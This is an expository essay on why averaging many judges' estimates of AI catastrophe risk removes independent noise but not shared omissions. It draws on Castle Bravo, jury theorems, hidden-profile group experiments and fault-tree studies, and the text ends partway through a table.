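# Shared omissions and independent noise in aggregated judgments of AI risk

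## What averaging removes and what it leaves

An aggregated judgment is a single estimate that combines the answers of several people or models, usually through a mean, a median or a vote. Many published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are aggregated judgments, since there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Combining answers helps when judges make unrelated errors, called independent noise, because some guess too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancel in the average. But the judges may also have a shared omission, meaning they all left out the same fact, mechanism or argument that would change a well-informed judge's estimate. Every answer is then off in the same direction, and the average is off by just as much. Adding more judges with the same omission doesn't reduce this error.

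A favourite illustration is Castle Bravo, the test of a fusion device that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the device, gives the forecast yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. (Brookings puts the forecast at 5 to 6.) In the usual telling, the designers all wrongly expected only the lithium-6, about 40% of the lithium in the fuel, to react, but the rest, lithium-7, reacted too. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the safety of particle colliders, repeats this account and credits Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg with using the test as an example of incomplete modelling.

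The Los Alamos physicists Bates and Chadwick (2024) say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the explanation is false. Their laboratory's modern codes show that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield, and colleagues at Livermore, the other American weapons-design laboratory, got similar results with their own codes. The designers did handle lithium-7 crudely, but this seems not to have mattered much. One of the first papers on how it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, came out on the day of the test, and by July the estimated rate of that reaction had grown more than sixfold. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw in the calculations, perhaps in the equations that relate pressure, density and temperature in the device's materials, and think the real reason may never be known.

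So a whole laboratory was wrong by a factor of about two, and nobody can say whether its calculation left something out or used a wrong value. The lithium story, itself a small case of shared error, circulated in internal Los Alamos documents as well as popular histories.

*Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) describes a telegram of 18 February 1954 in which the bomb's designers passed on an upper limit of 15 megatons. They did not expect a yield that high but wanted safety planners to allow for it. William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test, had used an even higher limit to set aircraft distances, which may have saved lives. The best estimate was too low, but the allowance for error was sufficient, at least for the aircrews.

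If Los Alamos had asked a thousand physicists to work from the same calculations, their average estimate would have been near six megatons.

### The panels and their numbers

Surveys of AI researchers are the simplest kind of panel. People who publish in the field each answer a questionnaire alone, and the organisers report the mean or median. In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities on many questions and can often argue and revise their answers, which organisers score once the outcomes are known. Later studies recruit superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in past tournaments, as a comparison group.

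*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered in rounds, seeing a summary of the group's answers before they revised their own. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. The study's threshold for catastrophe is much lower than those used in the estimates below, which makes its result sound far more alarming. The threshold would be met by more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026).

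Standing panels put new questions to the same people month after month. The best source of current numbers is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP last asked about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The question was about an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

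The newest panels consist of AI models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short written rationale. At its launch in September 2026, the panel had two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and AIRO publishes the median of their forecasts. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares those medians with LEAP's overall figures on a similar but not identical question.

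| AI-caused catastrophe by | LEAP experts, overall | LEAP experts, slow progress | LEAP experts, rapid progress | AIRO models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% | 12.3% |

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. LEAP's 2% is within that range, though it is a third of the models' median. The estimates depend more on the size of the event than on the choice of panel. When LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, the median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%.

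### Splitting the error in two

How much can a panel gain from its size? Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity, and write the answer of judge i as

xᵢ = T + b + eᵢ

Here T is the truth. The shared error b is the part of the mistake that all the judges have in common. The last term, eᵢ, is judge i's own noise: it averages zero, has standard deviation σ, and has no relation to any other judge's noise. The mean of the n answers is T + b + ē, where ē is the average of the noise terms. Its squared error is

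(b + ē)² = b² + 2bē + ē²

Now average this over all the panels that one might have drawn. The term b² stays as it is, and 2bē drops out because ē averages zero. To get ē², add up every product eᵢeⱼ and divide by n². Products of two different judges' noise average zero, which leaves n squares that average σ² each, and nσ²/n² is σ²/n. Therefore

expected squared error of the mean = b² + σ²/n

Only the second term contains n. The table assumes a shared error of 15 percentage points and noise of 20. Its typical error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the expected squared error.

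| Judges | b² | σ²/n | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 400 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 225 | 200 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 225 | 40 | 16.3 |
| 100 | 225 | 4 | 15.1 |
| 1,000 | 225 | 0.4 | 15.0 |

With only two judges, the shared error is already the larger part of the total error. The first ten judges remove almost nine points of error, while the last 900 remove about a tenth of a point. If somebody finds a missing consideration that accounts for half the shared error, b falls to 7.5. Three judges who know about it then have a typical error of 13.8 points, which is lower than any number of judges could reach without it.

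Real panels differ from this model in two ways that mostly increase the error but don't change b. The noise of people who read the same papers is correlated, and correlated noise shrinks more slowly than σ²/n. LEAP and AIRO also report medians, which protect against a few wild answers but are somewhat noisier than means if the noise is bell-shaped. In that case, using the median multiplies a large panel's noise term by about 1.57 and raises the typical error of 100 judges from 15.1 to 15.2 points.

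An estimate of 2% also cannot be 15 points too high. For small probabilities, it makes more sense to apply the same split to the logarithm of the odds, so that errors become ratios. If every judge has missed something that should triple the odds, a panel that answers 2% should have answered 5.8%, however many judges it has. LEAP's figure for 2050 and AIRO's happen to differ by about that much.

Instruments can measure a bomb's yield afterwards, but when judges estimate a probability, T is the estimate a judge would give after using all the information available at the time. The event then either happens or doesn't, so a judge who correctly says 30% will still be 30 points away from the outcome if it doesn't happen and 70 points away if it does. This gap comes from outcome randomness, the chance in the event itself that no available information could have removed. Scoring a forecast against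 what happened therefore adds T(1 − T) to the expected squared error. At 30% that is 2,100 in squared points, compared with 229 for the shared error and noise of the 100 judges above, so a single outcome reveals very little about how good the panel was. Castle Bravo had some outcome randomness too. Kunkle and Ristvet quote the commanders' finding that the important high-altitude winds differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, in the unlucky direction. A larger panel of meteorologists would not have helped, because the commanders also found that the forecast was already close to the accuracy of the wind measurements.

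### Four situations that "bias" blurs

Statisticians call b the bias whatever its source, so the term covers situations that need quite different remedies.

In the worst shared omissions, nobody on the panel is aware of the missing consideration. The lithium-7 story would be a clear example if it were true. Weighting the judges differently doesn't help, because none of them is better informed on that point. The consideration has to come from outside the panel or from new work by its members.

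Sometimes a few judges do know the missing consideration. Suppose it is worth 15 points and 5 judges out of 100 know it. The mean moves three quarters of a point towards the truth and is still 14.25 points off. The median does no better. The panel has the information, but aggregation discards nearly all of it. An organiser who sees only the numbers would take the five for slightly eccentric forecasters. Knowledge of lithium-7 may have been limited to a few people in roughly this way in early 1954, since the Bates and Chadwick history traces that first paper to Frye, a physicist at Los Alamos itself. But that knowledge would not have corrected the forecast.

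In a shared misweighing, by contrast, the judges know the consideration but all give it too much weight or all give it too little. The harm that Bravo did to the Marshall Islanders is an example. At a briefing around midnight before the test, the commanders discussed whether fallout could reach Rongelap, an inhabited atoll, and concluded that the atoll was safe because of the time fallout would take to get there. Fallout arrived within hours, and about 665 residents of the surrounding atolls received excessive doses of radiation. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the surprising yield was not to blame, because a bomb of the expected size would also have sent up a cloud large enough to contaminate the atoll. Asking the commanders to list more considerations would not have helped, because they had already considered fallout at Rongelap and needed a better estimate of that risk.

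In the same briefing, the group also knew of one consideration and rightly dismissed it. The forecasters had plotted a light wind at around 10,000 feet blowing towards Rongelap, as the most pessimistic assumption. Falling particles would spend only an hour or two in that layer and drift at most about 20 miles east before dropping into the trade winds, which would carry them back. The fallout that hit Rongelap came from the top of the cloud. Yet the low winds became part of the legend of the test, as a warning that the commanders had ignored. Anyone looking for omissions can make the same mistake. A forecaster whose rationale never mentions an argument has made an error if they missed it, but they may have thought it through and found nothing in it.

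LEAP's rationales show how hard it can be to sort errors about AI risk into shared omissions and independent noise. Forecasters disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, and Forecasting Research Institute staff report that some expected earlier warning events to trigger protective rules. The panel as a whole therefore did not omit this consideration, though some members may have, and others may have weighed and rejected it. Because members differ, part of any resulting error will average out. The average misjudgment will remain, and it could be large or close to zero.

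That example also shows that the risk can be lower than the panel thinks when a consideration is missing. A panel that overlooked protective responses altogether would have overestimated the danger, while one that overlooked a way for AI systems to cause harm would have underestimated it. Misjudging the speed of progress can also distort the estimate in either direction. LEAP's experts put the risk by 2100 five times higher under rapid progress than under slow, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both superforecasters and AI experts have lately expected too little progress. The bomb designers of 1954 forecast one yield too low and another too high within a few weeks. Romeo, the next test after Bravo, yielded 11 megatons, about three times its forecast. Koon, a Livermore design tested in April, yielded 0.11 megatons where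 its designers had expected about one, because neutrons from its first stage heated the second too early.

Omissions with opposite effects can also offset each other. Suppose a panel has missed a danger that should add 10 points to its estimate and a safeguard that should subtract 8. Its estimate is only 2 points too low. If a critic then tells the panel about the safeguard and nobody finds the danger, the judges will reasonably lower their estimate by 8 points and end up 10 points too low.

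## Why agreement within a panel cannot reveal a shared omission

The judges in the last example could not discover by comparing their answers that those answers were 10 points too low. Each answer is the truth plus an error, and the questionnaire records only the total. If the truth were 10 points lower and every judge's error 10 points higher, the panel would be exactly right, but its answers would be the same, and so would the mean, median, spread and any other statistic calculated from them.

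Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general version. Their judges are AI models that score many responses to a prompt, but the algebra is the same for forecasters who answer many questions. Write judge i's answer to question k as

xᵢₖ = Tₖ + aᵢ + eᵢₖ

Here Tₖ is the truth, aᵢ is judge i's constant tendency to answer too high or too low, and eᵢₖ is the rest of the error, which averages zero over all the questions. This time, the errors of different judges may have a part in common. Now pick a number hₖ for each question, in any way that makes these numbers average zero. Add it to the truth and subtract it from every judge's error:

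(Tₖ + hₖ) + aᵢ + (eᵢₖ − hₖ) = xᵢₖ

The answers haven't changed, and the errors still average zero. According to Proposition 4 of the paper, nobody can identify the shared part of such errors from the judges' scores alone. Identifying it requires either an outside anchor, meaning information about the truth that doesn't come from the panel's answers, or an extra assumption about the errors.

The result holds even if the panel's shared errors are known to average zero across questions. A panel that is right on average over 100 questions could still be 15 points too low on the question about catastrophe if it was about 0.15 points too high on each of the other 99. A constant error common to all the judges is also undetectable, since one can move it between Tₖ and aᵢ in the same way.

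Disagreement doesn't help, because it depends only on the part of the error that differs between judges. In the earlier notation for a single question, where b is the shared error, a judge's distance from the panel's mean is

xᵢ − x̄ = (T + b + eᵢ) − (T + b + ē) = eᵢ − ē

T and b cancel, so the typical spread of the answers is σ√((n − 1)/n) whatever b is, while the typical error of the mean is √(b² + σ²/n). The table compares two panels of ten judges, with values in percentage points.

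| Panel | Shared error b | Noise σ | Typical spread | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close agreement | 15 | 5 | 4.7 | 15.1 |
| Wide disagreement | 0 | 20 | 19.0 | 6.3 |

The panel that disagrees four times as much has less than half the error.

### Two worlds with the same survey

Suppose five judges estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%. These answers fit a true risk of 10% and a true risk of 25% equally well.

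| Answer | Error if the true risk is 10% | Error if the true risk is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | −4 | −19 |
| 8% | −2 | −17 |
| 10% | 0 | −15 |
| 12% | +2 | −13 |
| 14% | +4 | −11 |
| Mean: 10% | 0 | −15 |

Suppose that in the 10% world, AI systems from different companies fail for unrelated reasons, so one system can usually catch another's failures. In the 25% world, published test results imply that the systems would all fail in the same circumstances, but nobody on the panel has connected those results with the question. The judges in both worlds assume that failures are unrelated, and none thinks to write this down, so their rationales are the same too.

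The survey all but rules out a true risk of 25% with no shared error, which would almost never produce these five answers. But an organiser who considered only the two worlds in the table, and gave the 25% world a one in four chance before the survey, should give it the same chance afterwards. Anyone who reads the 10% as the true risk is assuming that the shared error is zero.

### What a majority converges on

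The best-known argument for trusting large panels assumes that the members' errors are independent, which rules out a shared omission. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. If every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and the voters' errors are independent, then a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to have a right majority, and this likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows. The votes are like tosses of a biased coin. As their number increases, the share of right votes settles near each voter's probability of being right, which is above one half.

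One can apply the theorem to risk estimates by turning them into votes, for example on whether the risk is above 20%. All five judges would vote no, and in the world where the risk is 25%, they would all be wrong. If each judge had a 60% chance of being right and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong in about one vote in a hundred.

Voters who cast secret ballots and never communicate can still make the same mistakes if they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, revise Condorcet's model so that the facts of a case affect the votes only through the shared evidence. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and watch the first ten jurors vote to acquit. Under Condorcet's assumptions, those votes wouldn't help you predict the eleventh. In a real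 court, you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well.

Competence also has a new meaning in this model. A competent juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would, where the ideal observer sees the same evidence and nothing more. Let m be the probability that the evidence leads this observer to the true answer, and for simplicity let it be the same for guilt and innocence. Let Mₙ be the probability of a right majority among n voters in Condorcet's theorem. The jury's majority is right if the evidence is sound and most jurors read it properly, or if the evidence is misleading and most jurors misread it:

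probability of a right majority = m·Mₙ + (1 − m)(1 − Mₙ)

As n grows, Mₙ approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches m. The table assumes that each juror reads the evidence properly 60% of the time and that the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases.

| Jurors | Right majority, independent errors | Right majority, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 11 | 75% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 88% |
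| Limit | 100% | 90% |

A larger jury is better at working out what the evidence suggests, but it has no more evidence than a small one. Shared omissions fit this model well, because even an ideal observer with the same evidence would lack whatever the panel left out.

Dietrich and List's model doesn't cover shared misweighings, because it assumes that jurors read any body of evidence properly more often than not. The encyclopedia describes a later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann that drops this assumption. It allows judges to do worse than chance in some circumstances, provided that their probability of being right is any given distance above one half at least as often as it is the same distance below. The majority of a very large panel is then right about as often as circumstances make each judge more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time on four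 fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. The majority of a panel of 101 will be right about 98% of the time on the easier questions but only about 2% of the time on the harder ones, where a single judge would be far more reliable.

Condorcet's conclusion depends on judges' errors being independent and on each judge being more likely to be right than wrong. Each assumption is plausible under some description of the judges' situation, but the two are almost never plausible under the same description. If we hold fixed everything the judges have in common, their remaining errors might be independent. But some of what they have in common will be misleading, and in those cases they are no longer more likely to be right than wrong.

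### When agreement is evidence

Surely agreement among competent judges must count for something. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which describes a method of accepting a decision if a person and a machine independently agree on it, states the usual condition: agreement indicates a correct answer as long as individual judges do better than chance. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the strength of this evidence for independent errors. If each of K advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, then all of them are right with probability pᴷ and all of them are wrong with probability qᴷ. A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability

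1 / (1 + (q/p)ᴷ)

At p = 0.6, that is 88% for five advisers and 98% for ten, so the reply is correct if errors are independent. If they aren't, the formula can greatly overstate the probability that the panel is right, and the user can't tell from the votes, because a unanimous vote looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

Disagreement is an equally poor guide to whether a panel has failed. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases. Yet Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time.

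Agreement based on shared evidence still counts, but only up to a limit. If a defendant is initially as likely to be guilty as not, Dietrich and List's formula for the jurors in the table gives an 89% chance of guilt after ten unanimous guilty votes, and 90% after a hundred or ten million. If the initial chance were 10%, no number of unanimous jurors could raise it above 50%. Their agreement is strong evidence of what the file suggests, but the file may be misleading.

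Agreement can even be a sign of shared bias. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One line-up in a hundred is biased, and there 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not the suspect is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 59% with ten. Human memory is so unreliable that ten witnesses would hardly ever agree in a fair line-up, so when they do agree, the line-up was probably biased. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

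The paper connects this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that acquitted defendants in capital cases if every judge found them guilty. The authors interpret the rule to mean that if no judge dissented, some evidence for the defence must still be undiscovered.

The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince* that the conclusions were mostly reasonable but a bit exaggerated. He didn't believe that more agreeing witnesses could reduce confidence to the level of a random guess, and suspected that an independence assumption produced this result. The result does require a strong assumption, that witnesses in a biased line-up provide no information about guilt. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge in a similar example that if the biased measurements carried even a little information, confidence would eventually rise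 again. But this assumption is reasonable for shared omissions, because by definition no judge has considered what was omitted.

Agreement within a panel is evidence that the panel is right only if it would agree more often when right than when wrong. In the two-worlds example, the panel would agree equally often either way, so the closeness of the five answers favours neither world.

### Grading judges without an answer key

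A series of answers contains more information than a single vote. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, shows that one can work out the accuracy of three judges from their answers to a yes-or-no test, without knowing any of the right answers, if their errors are independent. The idea is easiest to see when each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of question. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is cᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ), which rearranges to

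2cᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for their three accuracies. Agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% fit accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, but they also fit 10%, 20% and 30%, because reversing every judge's answers leaves the agreement rates unchanged. The full method also has two solutions, and Corrada-Emmanuel's experiments use the one in which the judges are more accurate overall. This assumption is mild, but it can't be justified from the judges' answers alone.

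If the same judges overlook something on a tenth of the questions and all give the same wrong answer there, their true accuracies fall to 81%, 72% and 63%. But the shared error makes them agree more often, which raises the equations' estimates to 90%, 83% and 74%. The full method sometimes detects this kind of problem, because correlated errors usually produce irrational numbers where the accuracies have to be fractions. Some correlated judges still pass this check, so passing it doesn't prove that judges are independent.

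Corrada-Emmanuel trained neural networks to predict whether people had a job, using separate records and separate features from US census data to make the networks nearly independent. Three networks unanimously chose the rarer label on 568 of 20,000 test records, and they were wrong on 144 of those records, about a quarter. The algebraic method estimated 169 errors without using the true labels, while majority voting would have estimated none because it counts every majority answer as correct.

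Medical statisticians meet the same difficulty when they evaluate several imperfect tests for a disease and have no definitive test. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derive the estimates for three tests and conclude that these estimates have no basis when the tests' errors are not independent. *Latent Class Analysis* (2021), a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, simulates surveys of 250 people with a true infection rate of 8%. When the simulated tests shared errors, three statistical models could agree and still be badly wrong. One model's estimate of the infection rate reached 37.5% in one simulated survey.

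### Information that can separate the two worlds

The schistosomiasis simulations suggest that the most direct remedy is to establish the true status of some cases. Estimates improved drastically when the researchers knew it for a fifth of the people. According to a National Institutes of Health summary, the statisticians Albert and Dodd found that it is nearly impossible to tell from test results which assumption about shared errors is right, but that the choice hardly affects the estimates once a small percentage of cases have a definitive result.

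Outcomes play this role for forecasts. If the 10% and 25% worlds seemed equally likely, a century without a catastrophe would reduce the probability of the 25% world only from 50% to 45%. Fifty comparable questions with the same shared error would be far more useful, since one would expect about 5 events in the 10% world and 12 or 13 in the 25% world. But the shared error can differ from question to question, as hₖ does in Afrin and Shihab's proof. Resolved forecasts about AI progress therefore help correct a forecast of catastrophe only if the same omission affects both.

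Logical constraints between answers can expose an error before any outcome is known. Suppose a panel gives a 40% chance that AI will surpass the best humans by 2040, and a 50% chance of a catastrophe this century if it does. The overall risk of a catastrophe this century must then be at least 20%, so if the panel puts it at 10%, it has made a mistake somewhere. The same kind of check works on AI models. Constraints limit the possible values of hₖ, because a change to one true probability forces changes to others, but they still allow a set of changes that are consistent with each other. In the 25% world, judges who assumed throughout that failures are unrelated could answer every follow-up question consistently and still be wrong.

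It also helps to know how the judges reached their answers. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (2024) recommends using knowledge of how medical tests work to decide which share errors, since different tests may measure the same biological marker. Similarly, a hundred forecasters who have each studied a different AI system are closer to Condorcet's voters, while a hundred who have read the same report are closer to Dietrich and List's jury. Both groups could give identical numbers. A reader may be able to tell them apart from their rationales, but only a reader who knows what is missing can find an omission there.

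In the 25% world, that reader might be an engineer from outside the panel who knows the test results. Presenting the results would give the panel more evidence, which can raise the limit on its reliability. But the panel would need to be able to check them, because in the 10% world someone with a mistaken theory might sound just as convincing. An outside critic who learned about AI from the same sources as the panel may also assume that failures are unrelated.

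## How a whole group comes to miss the same consideration

All five judges in the 25% world assumed that AI systems fail for unrelated reasons, and none noticed the assumption. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If each judge independently had a 30% chance of overlooking the test results, all five would overlook them in only about one panel in 400. Something probably affected all the judges at once, such as the wording of the question, the way the group talked, or what its members had read and studied. Most experiments on these influences deal with cars, student elections or causes of death, so they show how a panel on AI risk could go wrong, but not how often it does.

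### Causes missing from the question

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system could fail. The diagram puts the failure at the top, with branches for the main types of cause and smaller branches for particular faults. A forecaster who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe by adding up the ways it could happen is using a fault tree, even without drawing one.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), tested whether people notice when large parts of a fault tree are missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and results. Students imagined 100 occasions on which a car failed to start and divided them among the possible causes. One group saw six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two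 other groups each saw only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". All three groups were told in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students with the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief together, and 7.8% to other problems. Those who never saw these three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but put only 14% there. They gave most of the missing failures to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. Garage mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average also took the test.

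| Participants | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | Correct figure for pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing failures to "other", while the students moved only 16%. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still left more than half of the missing failures unaccounted for.

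Since the answers had to add up to 100, a missing branch could only change how people divided the failures among causes. In a second study, people who saw a tree with branches removed also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start. This second result matters more for AI risk, where surveys usually report the overall probability.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that participants made the "other" category too small mainly because the missing causes didn't come to mind. Unclear categories made the problem worse, since people filed some causes they did think of under a branch they could see. The experiment looked separately at how people generated causes and how they sorted them. It also varied how credible the tree appeared, to test whether participants trusted the diagram to be nearly complete, but credibility explained none of the effect. Because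 some of the missing failures were misfiled rather than forgotten, the table somewhat overstates how much people overlooked.

Experts have also missed branches in real systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the electrical cables for several safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. An analyst who gave each system a 1% chance of failing and treated the failures as independent would have put the chance of losing all five at one in ten billion. The judges in the 25% world made the same mistake about AI systems.

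Even when nothing is missing, the way a question divides up the possibilities affects the answer. In *Fault Trees*, people gave a branch more weight when the researchers presented it as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains such results by supposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for the alternative, then

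judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A more detailed description of an event usually brings more evidence to mind. People therefore give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although both phrases describe the same event.

Suppose AI catastrophe has a support of 2 and no AI catastrophe has a support of 98, which gives a judged probability of 2%. If a questionnaire names three routes to catastrophe and this doubles the support for catastrophe, the answer rises to 3.9%. If it lists safeguards instead and this doubles the support for no catastrophe, the answer falls to 1%. Everyone who receives the questionnaire reads the same wording, so the wording can create a shared error in either direction.

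Respondents might reasonably take a detailed list as a hint about what is likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. An arbitrary digit can't be a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

The formula is only approximate. It implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite always add to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. A detailed description still has an effect, but their result makes the size of that effect harder to predict.

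The Delphi study's list of 24 types of AI risk probably reminded some experts of dangers they would have forgotten. But a type missing from the list would have been as easy to overlook as the ignition system was when it was left out of the pruned tree.

### Facts that only one member knows

Even if one member of a panel knows about the missing branch, discussion usually doesn't bring it out, as Stasser and Titus (1985) found in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students were asked to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had four bad points, but Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose A.

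Other groups had the same facts, but Stasser and Titus divided them among the members so that each had reason to prefer candidate B.

| Facts | Each member read | The group knew between them |
|---|---|---|
| A's good points | 2 | 8 |
| A's bad points | 4 | 4 |
| B's good points | 4 | 4 |
| B's bad points | 1 | 4 |

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by combining their separate facts. Of the 21 groups in this position, 24% chose A and 71% chose B. All participants knew that other members might have information they lacked. Discussion still strengthened the mistake, raising the share of members who preferred B from 61% to 75%.

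Part of the reason is that a fact has more chances to come up when more members know it. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of coming up. If all four know it, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and if all the members of a group of twelve know it, the chance is 99%. A bigger group is therefore even more likely to talk about what everyone already knows. People also tend to bring up facts that support their own preference. After the discussions, members of the hidden-profile groups remembered more of the winner's good points than before, but most of them had already read those points before the discussion.

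In a third version, Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that some members leaned towards B and others towards C, expecting the disagreement to reveal A's merits. Only 12% of these groups chose A. Across both hidden-profile versions, seven groups chose A, and all seven started with at least two members who already preferred it. This suggests that when only a few members of a panel know something important, a lone member who knows better will rarely persuade the rest.

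Later studies have mostly confirmed the problem. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* that groups decided better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew, with a correlation of 0.56. In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch analysed 72 studies of almost 4,800 groups and found that teams which shared more information performed better. But teams shared less when their members knew different things, which is when sharing would have been most useful.

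People often judge badly even after they have seen all the relevant facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people part of the information about some job candidates, then the record of a discussion that contained all of it. The readers still rarely found the best candidate, because they judged the new facts in light of the preference they had already formed. So when someone points out a consideration that a whole group has missed, its members may all misweigh it. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups usually chose an inferior option even when they had a financial incentive to find the best one.

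These experiments deliberately divide the facts in a misleading way, and nobody knows how often knowledge about AI is divided like that. If each member's facts were a fair sample of the whole, a group that discussed only its common knowledge would usually reach the right answer anyway.

A survey can fail in the same way even if the respondents never talk to each other. In an example from *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, three jurors all know the same two pieces of evidence against a suspect, and each also knows a different piece in the suspect's favour. Each juror sees two reasons to convict and one to acquit, so they vote unanimously for guilt, even though together they know three reasons to acquit and only two to convict.

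### Judges who rely on the same sources

The jurors agreed because they had the same incriminating evidence. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models this effect mathematically. In the model, judges form opinions from cues, which are pieces of information that bear on the question. The model predicts how strongly two judges' answers correlate, and the correlation between the cues is especially important.

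A simplified model of the judges' errors shows why. Suppose every judge averages k sources and any two judges have s sources in common. All the sources' errors have the same variance v, and the errors of two different sources have correlation r. Pairing each source of one judge with each source of another gives k² pairs. In s of them a source meets itself and contributes v, while the other k² − s contribute rv each. The same count within one judge's own sources gives k pairs of a source with itself. Dividing the first total by the second gives

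correlation between two judges' errors = (s + (k² − s)r) / (k + (k² − k)r)

The table shows the result for judges who use five sources each.

| Sources in common | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
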